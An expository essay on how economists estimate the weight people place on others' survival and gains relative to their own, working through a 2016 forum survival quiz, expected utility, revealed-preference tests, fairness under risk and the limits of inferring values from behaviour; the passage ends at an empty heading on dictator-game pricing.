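# Measuring how people trade their own survival and gains against those of others

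## The question, and what a single choice reveals

Social preferences are preferences about what happens to other people as well as to oneself. Economists have studied them in the laboratory since about 1980, mostly by giving people money and watching how they share it. Much of that work uses people's choices to measure how much they value others' gains relative to their own. The same question applies to any good that one person can have at another's expense, and survival is the extreme case. Someone who puts other lives first may still accept a tiny added risk to others for a large improvement in their own chance of living. Calling that person "altruistic" is reasonable, but the label doesn't specify how much risk to others they would accept for a given improvement in their own chance.

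The idea of expressing this rate as a number goes back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he supposed that a person with utility P, dealing with someone whose utility is Π, might try to maximise P + λΠ, and he called λ a "coefficient of effective sympathy". λ is zero for an egoist and one for a strict utilitarian. Edgeworth thought that most people fall between the two, so that a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and he expected the fraction to shrink with the social distance between the two people.

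Modern experiments try to estimate a quantity very close to Edgeworth's λ, the weight on others, or w. It measures how much a person values a given gain to others relative to the same gain to self. A person with w = 0 is purely selfish, and a person with w = 1 cares equally about both. The weight can exceed 1, as it does for a parent who would die to save a child. A person who gives both sides some weight has a graded trade-off, so their choice depends on how much each side stands to gain or lose.

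### A survival quiz from 2016

In 2016 a user of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, posted a draft of a two-question quiz about this trade-off. Readers must assume that there is no afterlife, alien intelligence or parallel world that would make the outcome less bad, and that all the research and thinking that could improve the estimates is already done. They then choose between A and B, and separately between D and E, and if they refuse to choose, everyone dies.

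| Action | Only you survive | Only others survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| D | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| E | 10% | 25% | 65% |

"Survive" here means surviving into the very distant future, and the number of "others" is unspecified. In no option do both the reader and other people survive.

The post lists which choices match three value systems. A and D match someone whose core value is their own survival. A and E match someone who cares about the welfare of others, whatever the harm or benefit to themselves. B and E match someone who wants at least some thinking beings to survive and does not mind which.

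The author then concedes that real values are messier. Some of the people who picked the altruistic answers might let the others' chance of survival fall from 10% to 9.999% if their own chance rose from 5% to 85%. They do value their own lives, though less than other people's. The post calls it "infeasible to measure such complicated value-systems with any accuracy", at least for now, though its author hopes that clever people will one day find a way.

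### The arithmetic

The post does not work through its own odds. Doing so takes one tool, expected utility, which is the value of a risky option: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

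where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given the act and $U(o)$ is how much the person values that outcome. The theory does not require anyone to be selfish. It only requires that the person's preferences fit together in a certain way.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If walking dry without the umbrella is worth 10, walking dry with it is worth 5 and getting wet is worth 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Similarly, if a person ranks the survival of others above their own, we need to know how much more they value it to predict what they will do when the odds differ.

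Two of the numbers are free. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act comes out ahead. So we can set "nobody survives" to 0 and "only I survive" to 1, and then the value of "only others survive" is w. (This compares two outcomes by the lights of one person. It makes no claim that one person's happiness is larger than another's.) The four actions come out as follows:

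- EU(A) = 0.10 + 0.20w
- EU(B) = 0.15 + 0.10w
- EU(D) = 0.15 + 0.15w
- EU(E) = 0.10 + 0.25w

A beats B when 0.10w is greater than 0.05, which means w is above 0.5. E beats D under the same condition. Both comparisons involve the same trade-off, because going from A to B or from E to D adds 5 percentage points to one's own survival and takes 10 from the survival of others.

The answer key is therefore right about the altruist but wrong about the other two types. A purely selfish person takes the 15% chance of living over the 10% chance both times, and so answers B and D. A pure altruist answers A and E. Someone who only wants at least one person to survive adds the first two columns of the table, gets 30% for A against 25% for B and 35% for E against 30% for D, and also answers A and E. The quiz therefore can't be used to distinguish this person from an altruist.

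The key would be wrong whatever the odds, so a typing error in the odds can't explain the mistake. The key has both the egoist and the altruist choosing A over B. A must then give the better chance of surviving oneself and the better chance of others surviving. That means A also gives the better chance that somebody survives, so the third person must choose A too, but the key lists B for that person.

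To separate the three types, a quiz would need two questions with different thresholds. Suppose B offered a 20% chance of one's own survival and a 15% chance for others. Compared with A, that adds 10 percentage points to one's own chance and takes 5 from others', so anyone with w below 2 would choose B. The egoist would then answer B and D, the person who wants any survivors would answer B and E, and the altruist would answer A and E.

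### When the two answers disagree

Under the original odds, a reader who answers A and D implies that w is both at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, as does a reader who answers B and E. Both patterns therefore contradict expected utility unless w is exactly 0.5. This holds however the scale is set. Both pairs make the same change in the same three probabilities, so a person who follows expected utility must favour the same side twice, whatever values they put on the three outcomes, including misanthropic ones.

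Real people do break this rule, sometimes for reasons they will defend. In the best-known case, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Here too, switching from the first $1 million option to the gamble changes the odds in the same way as switching from the 11% chance to the 10% chance, so expected utility requires the same answer in both pairs. The usual explanation is that people are drawn to a sure thing, but it is hard to see how that could apply in the survival quiz, where every option leaves at least a 65% chance that everyone dies.

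Error seems a more likely source of mixed answers. If 100 readers all have a w well above 0.5 and each makes a mistake on one question in ten, then on average 81 will answer A and E, 1 will answer B and D, and 18 will give one of the mixed patterns. Under the posted key, 9 of those 18 would count as egoists and the other 9 as champions of sapience in general. An experimenter who knew that the two questions were the same could instead use the 18 to estimate how often people make mistakes, though the quiz was not designed for that.

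### What the graded trade adds

The person who lets the others' chance fall from 10% to 9.999% so that their own can rise from 5% to 85% gains 0.8 in probability on an outcome worth 1 and loses 0.00001 on an outcome worth w. They should accept if 0.8 is greater than 0.00001w, that is, if w is below 80,000.

That bound is very loose. An egoist, someone with equal concern for themselves and others, and someone who values the survival of others ten thousand times as much as their own would all accept this trade. Accepting it shows only that the person is not an absolute altruist. Combined with answers A and E, it places w between 0.5 and 80,000.

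Whether 80,000 is a high limit on w depends on who the others are, which the quiz does not specify. If they are some eight billion people, and the person's concern grows in proportion to the number of lives, then someone who accepts gives up 80,000 lives in expectation (0.001 of a percentage point) for eight-tenths of their own. That means they value each stranger's life at less than a hundred-thousandth of their own, a less flattering description than the one in the post. If the others are a group of ten, someone who accepts could still value each of them at nearly 8,000 times themselves. So a w for "others" as a group is not a weight per person, and comparing figures from different studies means little without knowing how many people "others" included in each.

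### From a bound to a number

Each choice so far gives only an upper or lower bound on w. If an offer raises a person's own chance of survival by g points and lowers the others' chance by l points, accepting it implies that w is below g/l, and refusing it implies that w is above g/l. To measure w itself, we need the indifference point, the terms of trade at which the person is equally willing to accept or refuse. Someone who is indifferent when an offer adds 5 points to their own chance and takes 2 points from the others' has a w of 5/2, or 2.5.

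A few well-placed questions are enough to get close to that point. The range from 0.5 to 80,000 covers several orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to halve it on a logarithmic scale, by setting each new threshold at the geometric mean of the two current bounds. The next offer should therefore have g/l equal to 200, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 80,000. Here is the whole sequence for a person whose true w is 3 and who makes no mistakes. Every offer starts from a 5% chance for oneself and 10% for the others.

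| Own chance rises to | Others' chance falls to | Threshold | Answer | w now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9.75% | 200 | accept | 0.5 and 200 |
| 55% | 5% | 10 | accept | 0.5 and 10 |
| 16.2% | 5% | 2.2 | refuse | 2.2 and 10 |
| 28.6% | 5% | 4.7 | accept | 2.2 and 4.7 |
| 21.3% | 5% | 3.3 | accept | 2.2 and 3.3 |

Five questions have reduced the ratio between the top and bottom of the range from 160,000 to about 1.5. Two more would reduce it to 1.1. Graded trade-offs must therefore be hard to measure for some reason other than the number of questions required.

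Experimenters more often use a price list, which is a fixed series of choices whose terms change steadily from one row to the next. The respondent goes down the page and at some row switches from one option to the other, and the indifference point lies between that row and the one before. At the end the experimenter draws one row at random and carries out whatever the respondent chose there. Since any row might be the one that counts, and only one will, the respondent does best to answer each row as if it stood alone. (Strictly, that argument leans on the same assumption that Allais attacked, that people judge one part of a gamble without regard to the rest.)

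A price list would need 31 rows to be as precise as the sequence above, so it is slower. But when the choices are real, refusing a trade under halving leads to a better offer next time. A respondent who notices this has a reason to refuse trades they would otherwise accept, which makes them look more altruistic than they are. A price list doesn't create this incentive, because its later rows don't depend on earlier answers.

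### Why real answers are harder to use

The table above assumed no mistakes, but a single mistake can make the estimate far too high or too low. If the person with a w of 3 mistakenly refuses the first question, the search moves to the range from 200 to 80,000 and never returns to lower values. Even if they answer every other question correctly, their final estimate is between 200 and 291, about 80 times too high. With a 5% chance of a mistake on each question, the chance of at least one in five questions is 23%. Asking some questions twice helps, and so does a price list, where an isolated mistake stands out in an otherwise orderly column of answers.

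The calculation also assumes that people treat 0.001 of a percentage point as exactly one thousandth of a full point, but few people have any feeling for so small a quantity. Someone who reads "9.999%" as "10%, basically" will accept the trade whatever their w is. Expected utility is also a better account of how people should choose than of how they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, doubts about its descriptive accuracy began in the middle of the last century, and experiments have added to them since the mid-1960s. An estimate of w from risky choices therefore also reflects how the person treats probabilities.

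Some people may have no w. A person can give one good absolute priority over another, so that no amount of the lesser good makes up for any loss of the greater. Philosophers call such a preference lexicographic, and the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* explain. Somebody who put the survival of others first in this sense would refuse the trade at 9.999% and again at 9.9999999%. Each refusal raises the lower bound on w, but none sets an upper bound. An experimenter with a finite set of answers therefore cannot tell this person from someone whose w is finite but very large.

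Even a clean estimate does not show why the person chose as they did. For instance, a low opinion of life as the last human being would raise w just as concern for others does.

The largest gap, though, is that nobody can carry out the choices in a survival quiz. Its answers are hypothetical, so they give stated preferences, which can differ from the revealed preferences inferred from choices with real consequences. The distinction owes something to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists have not gone that far, and the common view in economics and psychology is now that a preference is a state of mind and choices are evidence of it. Measuring w requires the common view, because under Samuelson's definition it would make no sense to ask whether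 a choice misrepresents what somebody values.

The quiz's author was asking exactly that, and was pessimistic mainly because people may not answer honestly. They expect disapproval if they admit to putting themselves first, and they may also deceive themselves, so an answer that matches their group's approved values carries little information. The author even asked readers not to publish their answers. If the author is right, better-placed questions will not help, since a respondent who wants to look like someone with a w of 1,000 can answer all five questions consistently with that value.

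## What choices can and cannot establish in theory

Even if every respondent told the truth and an experimenter carried out every choice, an observer might still be unable to measure w, because several sets of values could lead to the same choices. Economists call this the problem of identification: whether any amount of data could single out one set of values.

### What consistent choices allow

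In Samuelson's revealed preference approach, someone who buys one basket of goods when a different basket was cheaper must prefer the one they bought. The same reasoning applies to giving if we treat the money a person keeps and the money a stranger receives as two goods, each with a price.

Suppose Ruth twice divides 12 tokens between herself and a stranger. In round 1, each token is worth $1 if she keeps it and $2 if she passes it on. In round 2, each is worth $2 if she keeps it and $1 if she passes it on. She chooses $10 for herself and $4 for the stranger in round 1, then $4 for herself and $10 for the stranger in round 2. These choices contradict each other. In round 1, she could have produced the round 2 result with only 9 tokens (four to keep $4 and five to give $10), leaving 3 to spare. In round 2, she could also have produced the round 1 result with 9 tokens. If more money is better,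 no utility function can explain both choices, because it would have to rank each result above the other.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out loops like this one, of any length. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it using two relations. A result x is revealed preferred to a result y if the person chose x when y cost no more than x, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less. GARP forbids any chain in which each result is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

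Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better obeys GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. If a finite set of choices obeys GARP, some utility function explains all of them, and that function can be continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, the person never prefers extremes to a mixture of them). To find one, give each round t a number $u_t$ for how good its result was and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for the value of one more token in that round. The choices obey GARP exactly when some such numbers satisfy, for every pair of rounds s and t,

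$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t)$$

where $p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t)$ is how many more tokens the result of round s would have cost in round t. For Ruth that difference is −3 in both directions. So $u_2$ has to be lower than $u_1$ and $u_1$ lower than $u_2$, which is impossible.

Now suppose she had spent six tokens on each person in both rounds. She would have ended the first round with $6 for herself and $12 for the stranger, and the second with $12 for herself and $6 for the stranger. Each result would have cost 15 tokens in the other round, 3 more than she spent, so the inequalities hold when both u's are 0 and both λ's are 1. Afriat's construction then gives the utility function min(m + y/2, m/2 + y), where m is her money and y is the stranger's.

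But the product m × y explains the same two choices and gives different values of w. A dollar for the stranger is worth 50 cents of Ruth's own money under Afriat's function whenever she has less than the stranger, and $2 whenever she has more. Under the product, w is m/y and changes smoothly. If she has $9 and the stranger $10, w is 0.5 on Afriat's function and 0.9 on the product. The two functions also predict different behaviour in a new round. If a token is worth $1 kept and $1.50 passed on, a person with the product function ends with $6 and gives $9, while a person with Afriat's ends with $7.20 and gives $7.20.

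Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) describes utility in Afriat's theorem as ordinal, so any increasing transformation of a function that fits the choices also fits them. Squaring m × y, for example, doesn't change its rankings or w, because w is the rate of exchange between m and y. The gap between 0.5 and 0.9 does matter, though, and only more rounds at new prices can narrow it.

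When choices violate GARP, economists can measure how badly with Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index, the largest fraction of each budget at which the contradictions disappear. For Ruth's contradictory choices it is 9/12, or 0.75. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if a rejected result cost exactly as much as the chosen one. He also stresses that consistency doesn't restrict which objective a person pursues. A perfectly consistent person can therefore have any w.

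### When the weight on others changes

Here is how seven people would divide the tokens. All of them obey GARP.

| Who is choosing | Round 1: self, stranger | Round 2: self, stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Pure egoist (w = 0) | $12, $0 | $24, $0 |
| Constant w of 0.3 | $12, $0 | $24, $0 |
| Constant w of 1 | $0, $24 | $24, $0 |
| Spends half the tokens on each | $6, $12 | $12, $6 |
| Wants equal amounts | $8, $8 | $8, $8 |
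| Secures $5 for the stranger, then keeps the rest | $9.50, $5 | $14, $5 |
| Puts the stranger first absolutely | $0, $24 | $0, $12 |

A person with a constant w gives everything or nothing, except at the one price where they are indifferent. Anyone who splits the money at both prices must therefore have a w that changes with how much each side already has. This possibility doesn't show up in the survival quiz because expected utility makes w constant there by construction, but nothing similar makes w constant for dollars.

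A function that the economists James Andreoni and John Miller used in 2002 covers many of these cases. In slightly changed notation, it is

$$U(m,y) = \operatorname{sgn}(\rho)\,\left[m^{\rho} + k\,y^{\rho}\right], \qquad \rho \le 1$$

where sgn(ρ) is 1 or −1 and keeps more money better than less when ρ is negative. At any division of the money, the weight on others is

$$w = k\left(\frac{m}{y}\right)^{1-\rho}$$

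The parameter k is the weight when both people have the same amount, and ρ sets how fast the weight rises as the chooser gets richer than the other person. If ρ is 1, w always equals k, which is the constant case. If ρ is 0.5 and k is 1, someone with four times as much as the stranger has a w of 2. As ρ approaches 0, the person spends a fixed share of the budget on each side, and as ρ falls without limit, they care only about whoever has less. Economists call the function constant-elasticity because a 1% rise in the price of giving always lowers the ratio y/m by the same percentage, 1/(1 − ρ). Two rounds in which a person shares are enough to calculate k and ρ if the person's preferences have this form.

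If people's preferences don't have the form the function assumes, it can fit their choices exactly and still mislead. For the person who secures $5 for the stranger and keeps the rest, a k of about 0.05 and a ρ of about −2.6 reproduce both rounds exactly, so this person appears to care very little about a stranger who has as much as they do. But if they had only three tokens, each worth $1 to either side, they would give the stranger all three, because the stranger would still have less than $5. The fitted function predicts that they would keep about $2.09.

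Absolute priority is even harder to detect. Anyone with a constant w above 2 would make the same choices as the last person in the table. Adding more rounds can't settle the question, because Afriat's theorem covers this case too. As Dziewulski and colleagues state it, if a finite set of purchases fits a preference under which some nearby option is always better, it also fits a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function. Absolute priority is such a preference, so neither a finite record of giving nor a finite set of quiz answers can reveal it.

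### If everyone might survive

The quiz's author also mentions the case where the reader and other people both survive. With "nobody survives" still at 0, "only I survive" at 1 and "only others survive" at w, this case adds a second unknown, b, for the value of everybody surviving. People can reasonably disagree about whether b equals 1 + w. Someone who dreads being the last human alive may value joint survival at far more than 1 + w. Someone who only wants there to be some survivors sets both b and w to 1.

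A choice between two actions would distinguish them. Action X gives a 50% chance that everyone survives and a 50% chance that nobody does. Action Y gives a 50% chance that only the reader survives and a 50% chance that only the others do. The reader and the others each have a 50% chance of surviving under either action. X is worth 0.5b and Y is worth 0.5 + 0.5w. If the values of the two survivals add up, b = 1 + w, and the person is indifferent whatever their w. A person who dreads being alone chooses X, while one who wants some survivors chooses Y because it guarantees them.

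Without such a question, estimates of w go wrong. Suppose a reader is indifferent between a 50% chance that everyone survives and a 60% chance that only the others do. Then b is 1.2w. If b is 1 + w, w is 5. If having company adds another 0.5 to the value of joint survival, w is 7.5. One more indifference point is enough to determine this extra value, so w can still be measured.

### Risk, and changes too small to notice

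Under expected utility, a person's attitude to risk depends on how their utility curves between bad and good outcomes. In the quiz each side either survives or dies, so there are no intermediate outcomes and the curve doesn't matter. It does matter for money. Suppose someone must choose between $10 for certain for a stranger and a coin flip that pays the chooser $24 or nothing, and that they weight the stranger's gains by w relative to their own. An observer who assumes that people value gambles at their average payoff compares 10w with 12 and concludes that anyone who picks the stranger has a w above 1.2. But if the chooser is averse to risk and values a sum at its square root, the coin flip is worth about 2.45 to them and the stranger's $10 is worth 3.16w, so they pick the stranger whenever w is above about 0.77. The observer can therefore conclude that a person puts the stranger first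 when that person actually cares somewhat less about the stranger than about themselves.

The same thing can happen with lives when the number of others varies between options. To deal with this, an experimenter can measure the curve separately by also asking the person to choose between sure sums and gambles that affect nobody else.

Choices can also mislead an observer when they involve very small probabilities. An absolute altruist who reads 9.999% as 10% accepts the quiz's graded trade, then refuses the later offers that noticeably reduce the others' chances. An observer would estimate this person's w at somewhere between 200 and 80,000, even though no finite w describes an absolute altruist.

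Better questions can't get around this entirely. An offer tests whether w is above or below g/l, the reader's gain divided by the others' loss. Since g can't exceed 100 percentage points, only offers with a tiny l can measure a high w. If people overlook changes of less than 0.1 of a point, no offer can distinguish between values of w above 1,000.

Overlooking small changes also leads to a kind of circular preference. A respondent may see no difference between a 10% and a 9.999% chance for the others, or between 9.999% and 9.998%. After 10,000 such steps the others have no chance at all, and the respondent certainly sees the difference between that and 10%. Stating the loss as a number of people would make it easier to notice, but might also change how respondents feel about it.

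### Fair chances and final outcomes

*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito, 2013) opens with an example of two brothers who share everything. One finds a single Super Bowl ticket and can either keep quiet or tell his brother and flip a coin for it. The coin flip gives both brothers the same chance, but one still ends up without a ticket. People who care about fairness may care about equal chances (ex ante fairness) or equal results (ex post fairness), and the two can conflict.

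Expected utility can't represent a concern for equal chances, because a coin flip between two results is worth the average of the two and so can't be better than both. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, trace the conflict to the independence axiom, the rule that if you like x at least as much as y, you must also like a coin flip between x and z at least as much as a coin flip between y and z. Their example is someone who would rather have $8 for themselves and $5 for another person than $7 each. Suppose this person faces a coin flip in which heads gives them $1,000 and the other person nothing. They now prefer $7 each for tails, to make up for how badly the other person does on heads. This change in preference seems reasonable, but it violates the axiom. Fudenberg and Levine point out that five leading models of social preferences, including Andreoni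 and Miller's, can't produce this behaviour if we extend them to gambles using expected utility.

The survival quiz contains an example of its own. Action D gives the reader and the others the same chance, 15% each. Take someone who applies the constant-elasticity function to the two chances instead of to money, with k = 1 and ρ = −1. Their score for an action is minus the sum of 1 over each chance:

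| Action | Own chance | Others' chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | −15.0 |
| B | 15% | 10% | −16.7 |
| D | 15% | 15% | −13.3 |
| E | 10% | 25% | −14.0 |

This person always answers A and D. Under expected utility, that combination looks like a mistake unless w is exactly 0.5, and it counts as selfishness in the quiz's answer key, but it may be neither.

Fudenberg and Levine show that replacing gambles with average amounts can account for a preference for equal chances, but not for a preference for sharing the same fate. Someone who judges only the average amounts has no reason to choose between actions X and Y above, since each side has the same chance in both. They also show that nobody can care about both kinds of fairness and still have a fixed attitude to their own risks, because how much they like a gamble will depend on what happens to the other person at the same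 time. A separate measurement of risk attitude, which helped with the coin flip for $24, may therefore not apply to choices that involve somebody else.

Saito takes a more hopeful view. In his model, a person's value for a gamble is

$$V = \delta\,U(\text{average result}) + (1-\delta)\,(\text{average of } U)$$

where δ is the weight on equal chances and U is a standard function that subtracts α for each dollar by which the other person is ahead (envy) and β for each dollar by which the other person is behind (guilt). Three indifference points identify all three numbers. Suppose the person finds a $10 gain for the other exactly as bad as both of them losing $9, and a $10 loss for the other as bad as both losing $6. Then α is 0.9 and β is 0.6. Suppose also that a coin flip on whether the other gains or loses $10 is as bad to them as both losing 75 cents. This gives a δ of 0.9. Saito shows that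 a person whose α exceeds β will split the chance of winning a prize equally when δ is at least (1 + α − β)/(α + β), which is about 0.87 here, so this person would split it.

Saito cites an experiment in which Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni asked 60 people to choose between taking one euro, giving it to the Red Cross, and letting chance decide with equal odds. Fifteen let chance decide. With only one euro at stake, some of them may not have cared who got it, and expected utility theory allows indifferent people to randomise.

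Saito's model would still be a poor guide to the quiz. Because of envy, a person in the model considers it worse for others to survive without him than for nobody to survive. As long as β is below 1, this person answers B and D, as an egoist would.

In *Evaluating life or death prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) study gambles in which each person either lives or dies. They find that these gambles allow more ways to respect both fair chances and fair outcomes than gambles whose outcomes can take any value. But they address how to evaluate and allocate such risks, and someone whose own life is at stake may weigh it differently.

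### Beliefs and mistakes

The quiz asks readers to accept its odds, but they may privately doubt them. Someone who thinks the others would lose only half as much as an offer states will accept it more readily. If their w is 2, they will appear to have a w of 1. Their choices depend only on w multiplied by the loss they believe in, so choices alone can't separate the two. The economist Bernheim gives a simpler example. Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples because she misremembers the yellow box as full of bananas. An observer who knows what is in the boxes but not what she remembers will conclude that she prefers pears to apples.

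Under some conditions, choices can test beliefs and values together. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found such a test in 2015 for people who divide money between assets that each pay out in one state of the world, as Andrews explains. The test compares pairs of purchases in which the person bought more of one asset than of another. The pairs are chosen so that every state and every round appears equally often among the larger purchases and the smaller ones. The person's beliefs then cancel out, and so does the value of an extra dollar in each round. If the person's utility is concave, the larger purchases can't have been the more expensive ones overall. The test requires a dollar to be worth the same to the person in every state, which is plausible for small bets on the weather but not when the person is dead in one of the states.

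Mistakes need a model as well. The usual choice is the logit model, in which the chance that someone accepts an offer is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\,(g - wl)}}$$

with g and l written as probabilities. The term g − wl is how much better accepting is than refusing. θ measures precision: at θ = 0 the person answers at random, and as θ grows they almost always pick the better option. Suppose a reader faces each of two offers ten times. When an offer adds 10 points to their own chance and takes 5 from the others', they accept seven times. When it adds 10 and takes 10, they accept three times. Solving the two equations gives a w of 1.33 and a θ of about 25.

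That estimate assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If the reader's attention instead lapses on 30% of questions, however much is at stake, the same answers show only that w lies between 1 and 2. The logit model also assumes that θ is the same for every question, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that mistakes don't favour one side. It also has a well-known oddity with more than two options. If a reader picks A and B equally often and we add a third option identical to A, the model predicts that B's share drops from a half to a third, even though B hasn't changed.

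The assumption that mistakes don't favour either side matters most for w. If a reader's errors are balanced, they accept half the time at their true indifference point, so an observer who misjudges θ can still find w there. If something consistently pushes the reader towards refusing, the point where they accept half the time moves, and an observer using the model mistakes the push for concern for others. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that logit-style models have explained several sets of data well, but that repeated errors in the same direction distort the inference.

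### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do. Their argument applies to anyone who infers values from choices. They model a person as two parts: a "reward function", which holds the person's values, and a "planner", which turns any values into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

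For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any values. Here are some explanations for why a reader might answer A and E to the quiz.

| What the reader values | How the reader gets from values to answers |
|---|---|
| Others' survival, with a w above 0.5 | Picks the better option |
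| The exact opposite | Picks the worse option |
| Nothing | Answers A and E regardless |
| Giving the answers A and E, for their own sake | Picks the better option |
| Their own survival, with a w of 0.2 | Picks whatever looks generous |

More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever someone does to help the person, there is a possible reward function under which that action falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

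Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. A program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce an absurd explanation, such as a planner that ignores values or a reward for doing exactly what the person did. The absurd explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the values and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't separate a person's values from their exact opposite either.

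They then argue that the true explanation is longer, because it has to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and apparently the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 which choice was rational in the Allais problem, their subjects gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

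The claim that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones is less secure than the rest of the argument. The paper presents it as a conjecture and describes the supporting arguments as mostly qualitative. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. But the paper's negative conclusion depends little on the conjecture, because even if the true explanation were as short as the absurd ones, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

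Most of the table poses no practical problem for measuring w. We have to assume that quiz readers don't systematically choose what they like least, and no choice could confirm this, but almost everybody accepts it. The bottom row does pose a problem, because a person with a low w who wants to look generous is an ordinary person, and we can't tell from common sense how many such people there are.

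### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of "normative assumptions", which don't come from behaviour alone, will be enough to infer what people want from what they do. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Several lines of work can be read as proposals for which ones to use.

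One approach is to model biases that psychologists have already documented. Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with specific planning biases such as short-sightedness. This works to the extent that the list of biases is right. Bernheim doubts that it usually is, because we only partly understand most choice processes. He also sees a risk of circularity, where economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences and then infer true preferences from the remaining choices. He proposes disregarding a choice only when the person misunderstood its consequences. An experimenter can check this without knowing the person's values, for instance by asking Norma what she thinks is in the box.

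Another approach is to watch the same person in varied tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this solves an older version of the problem, in which the person always chooses optimally and the observer only needs to see more situations. It doesn't solve theirs, since the planner could behave differently in each task. But varied tasks become informative once we assume that something stays the same across them. Suppose a reader is indifferent at g/l = 4 when other people can see the answer and at 1.5 when nobody can. If their concern for others is the same in both settings, being watched accounts for most of the 4. A critic could reply that the audience made the reader think harder about the others, and the two numbers can't rule that out.

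A more cautious approach, partial identification, is to accept that many values fit and work out what they have in common. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have done this for the standard models in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they start from the fact that those models are wrong in most applications and look for the exact conditions under which each one still leads to the right conclusions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers the ambiguity that remains when the model is correct. For w, the approach means replacing a strong assumption with a weaker one and accepting a range. In the example above, if we assume only that wanting to look good never makes people appear more selfish than they are, the private indifference point puts an upper limit of 1.5 on w. This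 assumption could still fail, for example among people who admire toughness.

Recent work has mostly extended the consistency tests. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies Afriat's theorem to inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrews proposes GARP and related tests for evaluating language models without known correct answers. He argues that these tests are exhaustive, meaning that no further test of the same choices could show that someone who passes is irrational. That is a strong result about consistency, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because someone whose values were the opposite of an altruist's and who always picked the worst option by those values would make the same choices as a consistent altruist and get the same score.

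There may also be no single w to find. Bernheim suspects that people don't have a complete set of preferences in advance, but weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose, with weights that can depend on the setting. Suppose someone accepts anything from $3 to $5 for the same object depending on how the question is asked, and understands the question each time. Bernheim would say that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them, without trying to decide which figure is the true one. By the same reasoning, if a person's choices imply a w of 0.5 in one honest, well-understood version of a question and 2 in another, their w is between 0.5 and 2. A more precise figure would reflect the experimenter's decision about which version to trust.

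## Experiments that divide money

Most estimates of w come from variants of the dictator game, whose standard form Robert Forsythe and colleagues developed in 1994. An experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum of money and lets them pass any part of it to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say, so the dictator has no strategic reason to be generous. Forsythe's dictators passed on about 22% of a $5 sum and 23% of a $10 sum. Christoph Engel's meta-analysis *Dictator Games* (2011) reports an average of 28% across more than a hundred experiments. In his data, 36% of dictators gave nothing and 17% split the money equally.

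In the standard game, each dollar passed costs the dictator a dollar, so someone who gives $2.30 out of $10 and then stops must value the stranger's dollar at least as much as their own up to that point, and no more than their own after it. Their w is therefore about 1 at that division, not 0.23 (the share they gave), and the choice gives little information about w at other divisions. Someone who gives nothing has a w of at most 1 when they hold all the money, but it could be 0.9 or 0. To learn more, the experimenter has to change the price of giving.

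### Changing the price of giving

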